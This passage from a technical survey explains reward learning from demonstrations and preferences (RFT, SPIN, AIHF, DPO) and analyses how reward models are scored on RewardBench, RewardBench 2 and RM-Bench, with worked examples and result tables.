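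max over φ, min over π: E[(r_φ(x, y) − r_φ(x, y′))/β] + KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a demonstration and y′ is a sample from π. The reward is trained to widen the gap between their rewards, while the policy is trained to close it. Reward-learning Fine-Tuning (RFT), the algorithm in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, alternates between these two updates. In each round, RFT uses the current policy to generate responses to a batch of prompts, updates the reward with several gradient steps on pairs of demonstrations and samples, and then moves the policy towards the optimum for the new reward.

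Holding the samples fixed during the reward steps creates a problem. In the full objective, the policy reacts to every change in the reward, and the log-probability of a demonstration can't rise above zero. With fixed samples, nothing stops the difference r_φ(x, y) − r_φ(x, y′) from growing without limit. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe a practical version, which they attribute to a 2025 paper, *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, that replaces the linear difference with a log-sigmoid:

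L(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y) − r_φ(x, y′))]

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the demonstration as the chosen response and the sample as the rejected one. Existing code for training reward models can minimize it without changes.

The log-sigmoid also changes the reward that training finds. In the example with two responses, let p be the policy's probability of A. The probability that a demonstration of A is paired with a sample of B is 0.8(1 − p), and the probability of the reverse is 0.2p, so the best-fitting margin is ln(4(1 − p)/p). In the first round p is 0.5, the margin is ln 4, and the policy moves to 0.8, which matches the demonstrations. In the second round, because the samples and demonstrations have the same distribution, the best-fitting margin is zero. A policy optimised for equal rewards returns to the reference model's 0.5, and the cycle repeats.

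Small alternating steps avoid this cycle, but they settle at p = 2/3 instead of the correct 0.8. With β = 0.1, they settle at 0.78. They miss 0.8 because the log-sigmoid loss estimates how the demonstrators differ from the current policy, whereas IRL should find a reward that explains their behaviour relative to the reference model.

One experiment in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* suggests that contrasting demonstrations with samples teaches something useful about preferences. The researchers deleted all the rejected responses from the training set of Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained one model with SFT and others with IRL on the chosen responses. On test pairs, SFT gave the rejected responses higher probability than the chosen ones, while the IRL methods favoured the chosen ones. Raw log-probabilities depend heavily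 on length, so SFT's result may partly reflect longer chosen responses. But the methods scored the same pairs, so length alone can't explain why their results differ.

### SPIN as the DPO version

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) derive almost the same loss from a game between two versions of one language model, a method called self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). The old version answers the prompts in a demonstration dataset, and the new version learns a function that scores the demonstrations above those answers. They too reject a linear loss, because the score of the old version's answers would fall towards negative infinity, and they use the logistic loss, which is the same as the log-sigmoid loss.

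They then choose the scoring function so that the game needs no separate network. The score of a response is β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x)], where π_t is the old version and π_θ the new one. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for alignment, points out that the resulting loss is the same as DPO's. The old version serves as the reference model. It stays frozen during each round, and the newly trained policy replaces it at the end.

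Zeng and colleagues derive the same loss from IRL. They start from the log-sigmoid loss for the reward and write the reward difference as a difference in log-ratios, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO. They then drop the requirement that the policy be optimal for a separate reward and train the policy directly. The match with SPIN is exact if the reference model is reset to the current policy at the start of each round. SPIN is thus to IRL what DPO is to RLHF. It avoids a second network and the reinforcement learning step, but loses the check that fresh samples provide during policy optimisation.

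Resetting the reference model stops the cycle in the example. With β = 1, the policy reaches 0.8 after one round. In the next round, its samples no longer differ from the demonstrations, so it stays at 0.8. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the objective reaches its global optimum only when the policy matches the demonstration distribution.

That result shows where SPIN can converge but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the example, one round of exact training multiplies the policy's odds in favour of A by (4(1 − p)/p)^(1/β). With β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the odds jump from 1 to 4^10, or about a million to one, and the next round overshoots even further in the other direction. In practice, training stops long before an exact minimum. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* proves that its variant that learns the reward implicitly, as SPIN does, approaches a stationary point of the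 IRL objective in a finite number of steps. In a comparison by Zeng and colleagues, a second round of SPIN made the policy much worse, while a second round of IRL improved it. Overshooting might be the cause, but the experiment can't confirm that.

A developer who uses SPIN's implicit reward must also choose the reference model carefully. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, successive versions of it are identical, so the log-ratio between them is zero for every response. Zeng and colleagues therefore used the original SFT model as the reference when they tested SPIN's reward.

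### One reward for both kinds of data

Researchers combined demonstrations and preferences in games and robotics before doing so for language models. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) used both to train agents to play Atari games, and Li and colleagues report that these agents did substantially better with both sources than with either alone. Palan and colleagues (2019) and Bıyık and colleagues (2022) used Bayesian methods to infer rewards for robots, assuming the reward was a weighted sum of hand-picked features. Li and colleagues object that these methods have to generate new preference queries during learning, which are expensive to answer.

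Their own method, AIHF, works with fixed datasets and a neural network for the reward. It adds the IRL likelihood to the Bradley-Terry likelihood:

maximise w E_demo[log π_φ(y|x)] + E_pref[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))]

As in IRL, π_φ must be the best policy for r_φ. The weight w sets how much the demonstrations count. The AIHF paper, the IRL paper and the survey by Zeng and colleagues share several authors, so they are not independent assessments.

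Each round of the algorithm starts by improving the policy for the current reward, for example with PPO. The algorithm then draws a demonstration, a sample from the policy and a preference pair, and moves the reward parameters in the direction

w [∇r_φ(demonstration) − ∇r_φ(sample)] + (1 − σ(Δ)) [∇r_φ(y_w) − ∇r_φ(y_l)]

where Δ is the margin between the chosen and the rejected response. The second bracket fades as the network learns to rank the pair. The first keeps its full weight however large the gap becomes, and only disappears on average when the policy's samples resemble the demonstrations. The version in the survey applies the log-sigmoid to both, so that both fade.

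Li and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the average squared gradient of the objective after K rounds has an upper bound proportional to 1/√K, so running four times as many rounds halves the bound. A small gradient means that training has nearly stopped changing the reward, but the reward may not be the best one available.

The theory doesn't determine w, and the two terms differ greatly in size. A response of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a log-likelihood of −208, whereas a preference pair with no margin contributes −0.69. Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in a simplified version of the method, and the smallest produced the best policy, by less than a point.

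Other choices turn AIHF into earlier methods. With w = 0, the policy no longer affects the reward, so developers can fit the reward to the preference pairs first and then optimise the policy, which is RLHF. Leaving out the preferences instead gives IRL.

Replacing the reward with DPO's log-ratio, and training the policy directly, gives

maximise w E_demo[log π_θ(y|x)] + E_pref[log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))]

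where r̂ is the implicit reward. This is DPO with an SFT term. Zeng and colleagues identify it with Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), a method from 2024, and Li and colleagues call it Direct AIHF. In the idealised case where the policy can represent any distribution, it has the same optimum as AIHF, for the reason that DPO and RLHF agree under those conditions.

The SFT term addresses a weakness of DPO. In the three-response example of Xu and colleagues, DPO could move most of the probability to y3, even though the data contained no comparisons of y3 with y1 or y2. If y1 is also a demonstration, the SFT term penalises that policy, because moving probability to y3 makes y1 less likely. The objective is then highest when y1 has probability 1.

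A third variant, which Li and colleagues call Self-Play AIHF, keeps DPO's loss for the preference pairs and adds SPIN's loss for the demonstrations, with the policy's own samples as the rejected responses. As in online DPO, if the policy drifts towards y3, y3 will appear in its samples and training will make it less likely. Zeng and colleagues equate Self-Play AIHF with Self-Play with Adversarial Critic (SPAC), another method from 2024. They also list SPAC among the methods that use only preference data, so the two methods probably correspond more in the form of their loss than in the data they were designed for.

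### Pooling counts or adding rewards

AIHF's main theoretical argument is that RLHF amounts to learning one reward from the demonstrations and another from the preferences, then adding the two. Li and colleagues show this from RLHF's final policy, which multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by exp(r/β).

Suppose that, for the same two responses and β = 1, demonstrators wrote A eight times and B twice, but labellers chose B over A in three comparisons out of four. The SFT model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The Bradley-Terry reward is higher for B by ln 3, which triples B's probability relative to A's. The RLHF policy therefore weights A by 0.8 and B by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so A's probability is 0.8/1.4 = 4/7, or about 57%.

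AIHF fits one reward to all the data. With a uniform reference model and each demonstration counted as one observation, like each comparison, the log-likelihood is

8 log p + 2 log(1 − p) + 1 log p + 3 log(1 − p) = 9 log p + 5 log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of A. This is highest at p = 9/14, or about 64%. AIHF adds the eight demonstrations of A to its one win and divides by the total of fourteen observations.

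The methods differ more when one source is much larger than the other, or when the two agree:

| Demonstrations, A to B | Preferences, A to B | Probability of A, RLHF | Probability of A, AIHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 80 to 20 | 1 to 3 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 8 to 2 | 100 to 300 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 8 to 2 | 3 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

RLHF gives the same answer in the first three rows because it uses only the proportions within each source, so four comparisons move its policy as far as four hundred with the same split would. Li and colleagues regard this as the flaw in RLHF, since a small dataset produces a noisy reward and all of that noise passes into the policy. In their example, people actually like both responses equally. The demonstrations split 50 to 50, but ten comparisons happen to split 6 to 4. RLHF then gives the first response a probability of 60%, while AIHF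 gives it 51%.

In the last row, both sources favour A, and RLHF makes A more likely than either source would alone. Pooling gives a probability between the 80% in the demonstrations and the 75% in the comparisons, which is right if the aim is to estimate how often people choose A. But developers usually want a policy that picks the better response more reliably than the average person does, and by that standard RLHF's 92% could be an improvement.

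### When the two sources can share a reward

Pooling demonstrations and comparisons is justified if both measure the same quantity. AIHF relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this property, a person who is four times as likely to produce A as B when writing freely must also favour A by 4 to 1 when shown only those two.

Writing and judging may not be related in this way. The formula treats a demonstrator as choosing among all possible responses, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption of complete information is a limitation. A contractor might never think of an elegant proof but still recognise it as the better answer when they see it. In the example, demonstrators may have written A because it was easier. The comparisons would then be better evidence about quality, and pooling them with the eight demonstrations would make the reward worse.

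The results also depend on β. In their pooling analysis, Li and colleagues divide the reward margin by β for both sources, but their training objective divides it only for the demonstrations and uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the preferences. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.14 fits demonstrators writing A 80% of the time, but it predicts that labellers will choose A only 53% of the time. The demonstrations therefore dominate, and AIHF gives A a probability of about 79%. RLHF with the same β goes to the opposite extreme, because dividing the labellers' margin of ln 3 by β multiplies the odds against A by 3^10, and A's probability falls to about one in 15,000. Each result depends mainly on which source β amplifies, so the gap between 4/7 and 9/14 understates how differently the methods can behave with a typical β.

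The reference model raises a deeper difficulty. For demonstrations and comparisons to follow one choice model, the probability that a labeller picks y_w should be

π_φ(y_w|x) / [π_φ(y_w|x) + π_φ(y_l|x)]

This formula contains the reference model's probabilities as well as the rewards. It reduces to Bradley-Terry only when the reference model gives both responses the same probability. Li and colleagues get this by assuming a uniform distribution, but a language model's distribution is far from uniform. If two answers have equal rewards, β = 1, and one answer has a log-probability of −120 while a shorter one has −60, the full formula predicts that labellers would choose the shorter one with odds of e^60 to 1. Labellers don't judge answers this way, so the plain Bradley-Terry loss is the sensible choice. But with a real language model as the reference, the two terms of AIHF no longer describe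 the same decision-maker.

Changing the reference model can reverse the reward's ranking of A and B, even with the same data, because the demonstrations add to the reward only what the reference model doesn't already account for. Suppose the reference model in the example is an SFT model that already writes A 80% of the time. Equal rewards would then fit the demonstrations perfectly, and scoring A above B would make them less likely. With β = 1, the best fit to the original fourteen observations now scores B above A by 0.36, whereas with a uniform reference model it scored A above B by 0.59.

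This applies to the larger AIHF experiment. Its demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and its starting model had already been trained on UltraChat with SFT. In theory, the demonstrations would then act mostly as a regulariser, pulling the reward margins towards zero. They could add positive information only where the SFT model had failed to match them.

### Demonstrations that always win

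Every practical version of these methods labels the demonstration as better than the model's sample. Zeng and colleagues call this reasonable if the demonstrations are high quality. An example from Chen and colleagues shows how this assumption can fail. The prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration says it has no access to current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. The model's answer, which training rejects, puts the share who commute by car at 55%. Most British commuters travel by car, so the rejected answer may well be closer to the truth, even if the model invented the figure.

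The reward might learn from this pair to favour answers that admit uncertainty, which would be useful. It might also learn to favour a stock disclaimer, or whatever else distinguishes the demonstrator's prose from the model's. In a preference pair, the two responses often come from similar models, and a person has at least compared their content. Here the source of the text determines the label, so using any feature that reveals the source reduces the loss. According to Zeng and colleagues, UltraChat's dialogues come from OpenAI's Turbo models, so a reward trained on it may partly learn to distinguish one language model's style from another's.

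Alternating updates offer some protection. Once the policy has copied a stylistic habit, that habit no longer separates samples from demonstrations, so the reward has to be based on another difference. This correction doesn't happen when the reward is trained against a single batch of old samples. The Anthropic-HH experiment is also mildly reassuring. Language models wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses in that dataset, so a method that had only learned to recognise the demonstrations' source should have had little success in separating chosen responses from rejected ones. It could still have relied on a surface feature that labellers favoured, such as length.

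Marking good samples as rejected does more harm as the policy improves. If samples and demonstrations are equally good on average, the wrong labels tend to cancel, because a response that loses in one pair will win in another. If the policy becomes better than the demonstrators, most of the labels are wrong, and training pulls the reward back towards the demonstrators' weaker standard. As with any wrong label, the log-sigmoid loss makes this pull strongest when the reward model correctly scores the rejected sample far above the demonstration. Adding genuine preference pairs or reducing w as the policy improves can counteract this, but neither identifies which samples were better than the demonstrations.

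AIHF's tests on simulated robots avoided this situation by design. Li and colleagues saved versions of an agent at different stages of training, used the best ones for the demonstrations, and made the preference pairs from the poor and middling ones. In the Hopper task, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, the average true scores were 3,559 for the demonstrations, 3,025 for the preferred behaviour and 2,345 for the rejected behaviour. AIHF produced better policies than RLHF there, as expected when the demonstrations are better than anything in the preference data. The experiment is a fair test for a developer with excellent demonstrations, but it doesn't test mediocre ones.

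Li and colleagues also examined the reward itself, using film reviews and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They trained on 1,000 preference pairs and 1,000 demonstrations, then scored each policy's reviews with the reward model used to train it. AIHF's scores had nearly the same distribution as the true ones, while RLHF's were distributed very differently. This supports the claim that AIHF's reward stays accurate on its own policy's output. However, two sets of scores can have the same distribution and still rank individual reviews differently, so pairwise accuracy would have been a more direct test.

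### The cost of joint training

RLHF fits its reward once, from a fixed dataset, but AIHF needs new samples and an improved policy every time it updates the reward, so it repeats the most compute-intensive stage of RLHF each time. With PPO, the policy, reference model, reward model and value network all take up memory at the same time.

Li and colleagues couldn't run AIHF with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each, so they used an online form of DPO for the policy step. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

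The reward model that Zeng and colleagues tested on RewardBench scored slightly above a Bradley-Terry model, and its training procedure required even less computation. According to their description, the starting model generated the rejected responses for the UltraChat prompts, and the reward model then trained on these pairs together with the ordinary preference pairs. This is Bradley-Terry training on a larger dataset in which some responses are labeled by their source, because the procedure doesn't collect new samples from an improving policy. It tests whether demonstrations add useful pairs, but it omits the alternation between reward and policy that AIHF's theory depends on.

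## What RewardBench measures and how each kind of model is scored

RewardBench is a set of test pairs with a public leaderboard. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it in March 2024 and described it in the launch post, *RewardBench* (2024), as the first benchmark and leaderboard for RLHF reward models. Zeng and colleagues tested their demonstration-trained reward model on it.

Each test item is a trio of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In one trio, a writer asks how best to describe an assassination in a book. The chosen response gives ten tips, such as building tension beforehand and exploring the aftermath. The rejected response is a refusal, on the grounds that writing about violence might perpetuate harmful attitudes. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and it gets the trio right if the tips score higher.

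### The five sections and their weights

| Section | Pairs | Sources | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench | 2/9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench, LLMBar | 2/9 |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, Ai2's own refusal data | 2/9 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | PRM800K, HumanEvalPack | 2/9 |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Test sets from four older preference datasets | 1/9 |

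Each pair in the Chat category has a good answer and a clearly weaker one. For 290 of the pairs, Lambert and colleagues took the chosen response from a strong language model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and the rejected one from a weaker model, such as Alpaca 7B. The other 68 come from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had rated answers out of ten. The researchers checked the pairs by hand and threw out about 10% of the MT-Bench responses, but a chosen answer can still be wrong. In one pair they kept, the task is to count how often certain words occur in a paragraph. "Amazon" occurs seven times, but the chosen answer gives two and the rejected answer gives one.

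Chat Hard contains MT-Bench answers with similar ratings, along with trick questions from LLMBar, a dataset built to fool language models that act as judges. In about half the section's examples, the rejected response is a fluent answer to a slightly different prompt. Starling-RM-34B, one of the best open reward models in the 2024 results, ranked only 31.3% of the pairs correctly in one subset of this kind.

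In 490 of the 740 Safety pairs, the chosen response refuses a dangerous or offensive request or otherwise avoids harm. In the other 250, the prompt only sounds dangerous and the chosen response answers it. A reward model that always scored the refusal higher would therefore get about 66%. The section average can hide this kind of bias, so the subset scores are more informative. UltraRM-13b scored the refusal higher for only 18% of dangerous prompts but scored the answer higher for 94.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite bias, scoring the refusal higher for 93% of dangerous prompts and the answer higher for only 41.6% of the harmless ones.

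Prior Sets combines test data from Anthropic's Helpful and HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) datasets, Stanford Human Preferences and OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize*. Lambert and colleagues gave it half the weight of each of the other sections because its labels are noisy and its tasks are poorly defined.

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair counts equally. In Reasoning, mathematics and code each contribute half the score. In Prior Sets, each dataset counts equally, so the 221 pairs from Anthropic HHH count as much as the 9,000 pairs of summaries. With this weighting, one Chat pair affects the overall score between five and six times as much as one code pair.

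### Who wrote the Reasoning responses

The 447 mathematics pairs use questions from MATH, a dataset of difficult problems, and solutions from PRM800K. The chosen response is a human-written reference answer, and the rejected response is an incorrect solution by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.

The 984 code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 problems in each of six programming languages. The chosen program works and the rejected one has a bug, and the two often differ by only one or two tokens. Lambert and colleagues don't state who wrote the buggy programs, so only the math pairs are known to contrast human and model authorship. That contrast would matter less for code, because two nearly identical programs give a reward model few clues about who wrote them.

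In mathematics, however, a reward model could choose correctly by recognising the style of the reference answers without following the argument. Lambert and colleagues warn that the formats in the Reasoning section may contain such spurious cues. Demonstration-augmented rewards may be especially sensitive to them, because their training also labels some responses by source. A reward trained on demonstrations from OpenAI's models, for example, might score higher in Chat by favouring the chosen GPT-4 Turbo answers, but lower in mathematics by favouring the rejected GPT-4 solutions.

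### Scoring a classifier and a DPO model

Lambert and colleagues call a reward model with a scalar output a classifier. To test one, they compare its scores for the two responses.

For a DPO model, RewardBench compares the two responses' log-ratios between the policy and the reference model, which rank the responses in the same order as the implicit rewards. The evaluation can run the two models one after the other, so they needn't be in memory together.

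The leaderboard also includes models that read both responses at once and output a preference, and ordinary chat models prompted to judge which response is better. These chat models may use the same language model as a DPO evaluation, but they give their judgment as text.

### Leaving out the reference model

Some developers release a DPO model without saying which reference model they used. An evaluator can then rank responses by the policy's log-probability alone, but Lambert and colleagues found that this usually costs a lot of accuracy. They tested 14 models both ways:

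| Model | Average with reference | Average without | Change in Chat | Change in Chat Hard | Change in Safety | Change in Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
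| Mean of all 14 | 74.5 | 62.9 | −0.3 | −20.8 | −28.3 | +3.2 |

These averages exclude Prior Sets and don't exactly match the leaderboard's section scores for the same models. Every model scored between 4.5 and 18 points lower overall without the reference.

The losses are in Chat Hard and Safety, while most models did slightly better in Reasoning. Code may explain part of this difference, because when two programs differ by only a couple of tokens, their length and general wording affect both log-probabilities almost equally, and the reference model has little to correct. Yuan and colleagues found that they could omit the reference model with little loss in performance, but that result also came from mathematics and clearly doesn't extend to safety or trick questions.

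The large gain for Qwen in Chat suggests a different problem, that the leaderboard may have used the wrong reference model. Qwen's developers said they had used DPO but didn't clearly document the reference. When Lambert and colleagues deliberately used a similar but incorrect reference model, accuracy fell to roughly chance. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored only 53.6 in Chat with the reference assumed for the leaderboard. If that reference was wrong, the score is weak evidence of the quality of the reward that DPO training produced.

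### The control for length

Reward models often favour long responses, so Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that chosen responses are about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. One Chat subset tests for this bias by pairing chosen responses from Llama 2 Chat 70B, whose answers average 1,790 characters, with rejected ones from Guanaco 13B, whose answers average 1,774. More than ten reward models exceeded 90% accuracy on this subset, so they must have used something other than length.

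The control doesn't hold for every pair. The ten writing tips are longer than the refusal they are paired with, and some other refusals in Safety are only one sentence long. Lambert and colleagues say a full account of length bias would need more detailed statistical tests.

### DPO models on the 2024 leaderboard

Zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model that Hugging Face trained from Mistral 7B, scored 71.8 overall. The table compares it with other DPO models and two classifiers:

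| Model | Type | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-beta | DPO | 71.8 | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| zephyr-7b-alpha | DPO | 73.4 | 91.6 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 53.5 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | DPO | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | DPO | 77.4 | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Classifier | 79.3 | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
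| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Classifier | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that recent DPO models score well on RewardBench, except on Prior Sets. Classifiers lead the table, but several of these DPO models nearly match purpose-built reward models in the four main sections, even though developers released them as chatbots. Zephyr-7b-beta is slightly ahead of RM-Mistral-7B in Chat Hard and Reasoning and slightly behind in Chat, but it trails by 26 points in Safety and 23 in Prior Sets.

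Prior Sets can change the ranking even with its reduced weight. On the four main sections alone, StableLM 2 averages 81.0 and RM-Mistral-7B 79.8, but adding Prior Sets reverses their order. So scores that include Prior Sets aren't comparable with scores that leave it out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, describes RewardBench as having only the four main sections. Zephyr-7b-beta averages 74.2 on those four.

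Some classifiers had trained on other examples from the datasets in Prior Sets, which could account for part of their lead. But the Starling classifiers hadn't, and the 34-billion-parameter version still scored 71.4 on Prior Sets. Lambert and colleagues don't explain why DPO models are weak on these datasets.

Some DPO models also score responses that they wrote themselves. Tulu 2 DPO 70B wrote the 95 chosen responses in one Chat subset, and zephyr-7b-beta wrote some of the Safety responses. A DPO model might favour its own style. Tulu 2 DPO 70B ranked all 95 pairs in that Chat subset correctly, but so did several classifiers.

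### Why the leaderboard can't isolate the objective

The two Zephyr models have the same objective and starting model and differ only in how the developers filtered the preference data, yet their Safety scores are 13.3 points apart. Changing the starting model can have a similar effect. Zephyr-7b-gemma, which follows a similar recipe on Google's Gemma model, scored 66.4 overall and 52.9 in Safety.

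Model size also affects scores, but not consistently. Tulu 2 DPO models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained on the same data, scored 71.7, 73.4 and 76.1. Qwen1.5 chat models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters scored 68.7, 69.8 and 68.2. The leaderboard also includes a reward model with only 400 million parameters.

Developers also use different criteria to choose which version of a model to release. A team building a classifier can choose the version that ranks held-out pairs best, while a team building a chatbot will usually choose the one that writes the best answers. A classifier's lead on the leaderboard could therefore reflect how its developers chose the version they released. A fair comparison of objectives has to use the same selection criterion, as well as the same starting model and data.

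### RewardBench 2

By 2025, the best reward models scored so high on RewardBench that it barely separated them. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., ICLR 2026) gives the reward model four responses to most prompts. Only one is correct, and the model must score it above the other three, so random scoring gets 25% instead of 50%.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A response without hallucinations or other basic errors |
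| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A response that obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | An appropriate decision to help or refuse |
| Focus | 495 | A response to the actual prompt, not a slightly altered one |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally correct answers |

The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations. This makes it less likely that a reward model has seen the questions in training. In the original RewardBench, many prompts came from well-known public tests.

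Ties is the only domain that doesn't use the four-response format, and the only one that uses the distances between scores. For "Name a color of the rainbow", the reward model should score every correct colour above every incorrect one, with a gap larger than the spread among the correct colours. If it gives red 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.0, it passes, because the gap between green and brown is 1.6 and the spread between red and green is 0.4. If green's score were 1.2, the order would still be right, but the model would fail the margin test. In reinforcement learning, such a reward would push the policy towards red over green much more strongly than towards green over brown.

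Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The format alone could explain much of that. If a reward model had a 90% chance of getting each comparison right, and its errors were independent, it would score the chosen response above all three rejected ones only 73% of the time. The real effect should be smaller because errors on the same prompt aren't independent. A chosen response with an unusually low score may lose to all three. The new prompts and harder domains probably account for the rest.

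Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks match less closely for other developers' models than for models the team trained itself. They suggest that those developers may have tuned their models to the first RewardBench. High scores on it may therefore partly reflect years of selecting models by their results on the same public test.

### The leaders since 2024

The 94.1 that Wang and colleagues reported on RewardBench in October 2024 is no longer the best result. By June 2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects reported results, listed 97.8 for an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The page's best score for RewardBench 2 was 92.1, with no model named. Such a page is weaker evidence than a leaderboard whose operators run the tests, but if the 97.8 is accurate, models have almost no room left to improve on RewardBench.

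Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the ranking in Malik and colleagues' paper with 84.1, ahead of much larger models. It scores 98.4 in Focus and 96.7 in Safety but only 66.3 in Precise Instruction Following. The next four are LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b at 82.1, LMUnit-llama3.1-70b at 80.5, Databricks's PGRM at 80.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5.

Three of these five, the two LMUnit models and Gemini, are language models acting as judges. The ranking doesn't give the training objective of Skywork-Reward-V2 or PGRM. Malik and colleagues' own best model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, is eleventh at 76.1. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which is in the top ten, comes from work on quantile regression, a way to predict a distribution of scores instead of a single value. The ranking labels none of its leading models as DPO models. Implicit rewards may do worse, or few developers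 may now submit them, so their absence is weak evidence about the objective. The judges in the ranking date from 2025, and newer language models may score higher.

### Style and subtle errors in RM-Bench

The original RewardBench often pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) try to remove this shortcut. GPT-4o wrote both responses for about four-fifths of the prompts. The rest are harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. For chat prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and kept one correct and one incorrect.

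One example is a question about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and an incorrect one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect answer raised its score to 4.66.

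RM-Bench measures this weakness. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Every correct version is compared with every incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026) follows the same procedure. Normal accuracy covers pairs in the same style. Easy accuracy covers pairs in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers pairs in which the incorrect response does. In chat, the hard comparisons include correct answers averaging 40 tokens against incorrect ones averaging 489.

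The best model in the 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1. Its accuracy was 89.0 on easy pairs, 74.7 on normal pairs and 46.6 on hard pairs, so style could push it below chance. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO model, had the opposite bias, scoring 57.5 on easy pairs and 69.4 on hard ones. These results are now dated, since Wizwand lists 96 for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

Liu and colleagues also compared DPO models and classifiers from the Tulu 2.5 series, matched by preference dataset. The DPO models used Tulu 2 13B as the reference. Average accuracies were:

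| Training data | Classifier | DPO with reference | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

DPO won on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. This is better evidence about the objective than a public leaderboard, because the difference can't come from the preference data. But all the models did poorly, and Liu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of each gap comes from chance.

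RM-Bench attributes DPO's lead to the reference model, since removing it lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points. The drop shows that a DPO model's log-probability alone is a poor score, but it doesn't show why the full implicit reward beats a classifier, which doesn't use a reference model. The subjects tested may partly explain the lead. Mathematics and code make up half of the RM-Bench average, and Razin and colleagues also found implicit rewards more accurate than explicit ones on those subjects after training on general chat.

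## Bradley-Terry and DPO rewards trained on the same data

When Ai2 released RewardBench in March 2024, its researchers described the question of how DPO models compare with classifiers as unstudied. Lin and colleagues tested it directly later that year by training both kinds of reward from the same language models on the same pairs. They started from three models that could already follow instructions: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and an SFT version of Mistral-7B. The data came from six public preference datasets:

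| Dataset | Size | Who chose the better response | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | GPT-4 | Training and testing |
| HH-RLHF | 115,000 | People | Training and testing |
| Chatbot Arena | 22,000 | People | Training and testing |
| Nectar | 365,000 | GPT-4 | Testing |
| Summaries | 92,000 | People | Testing |
| WebGPT | 13,000 | People | Testing |

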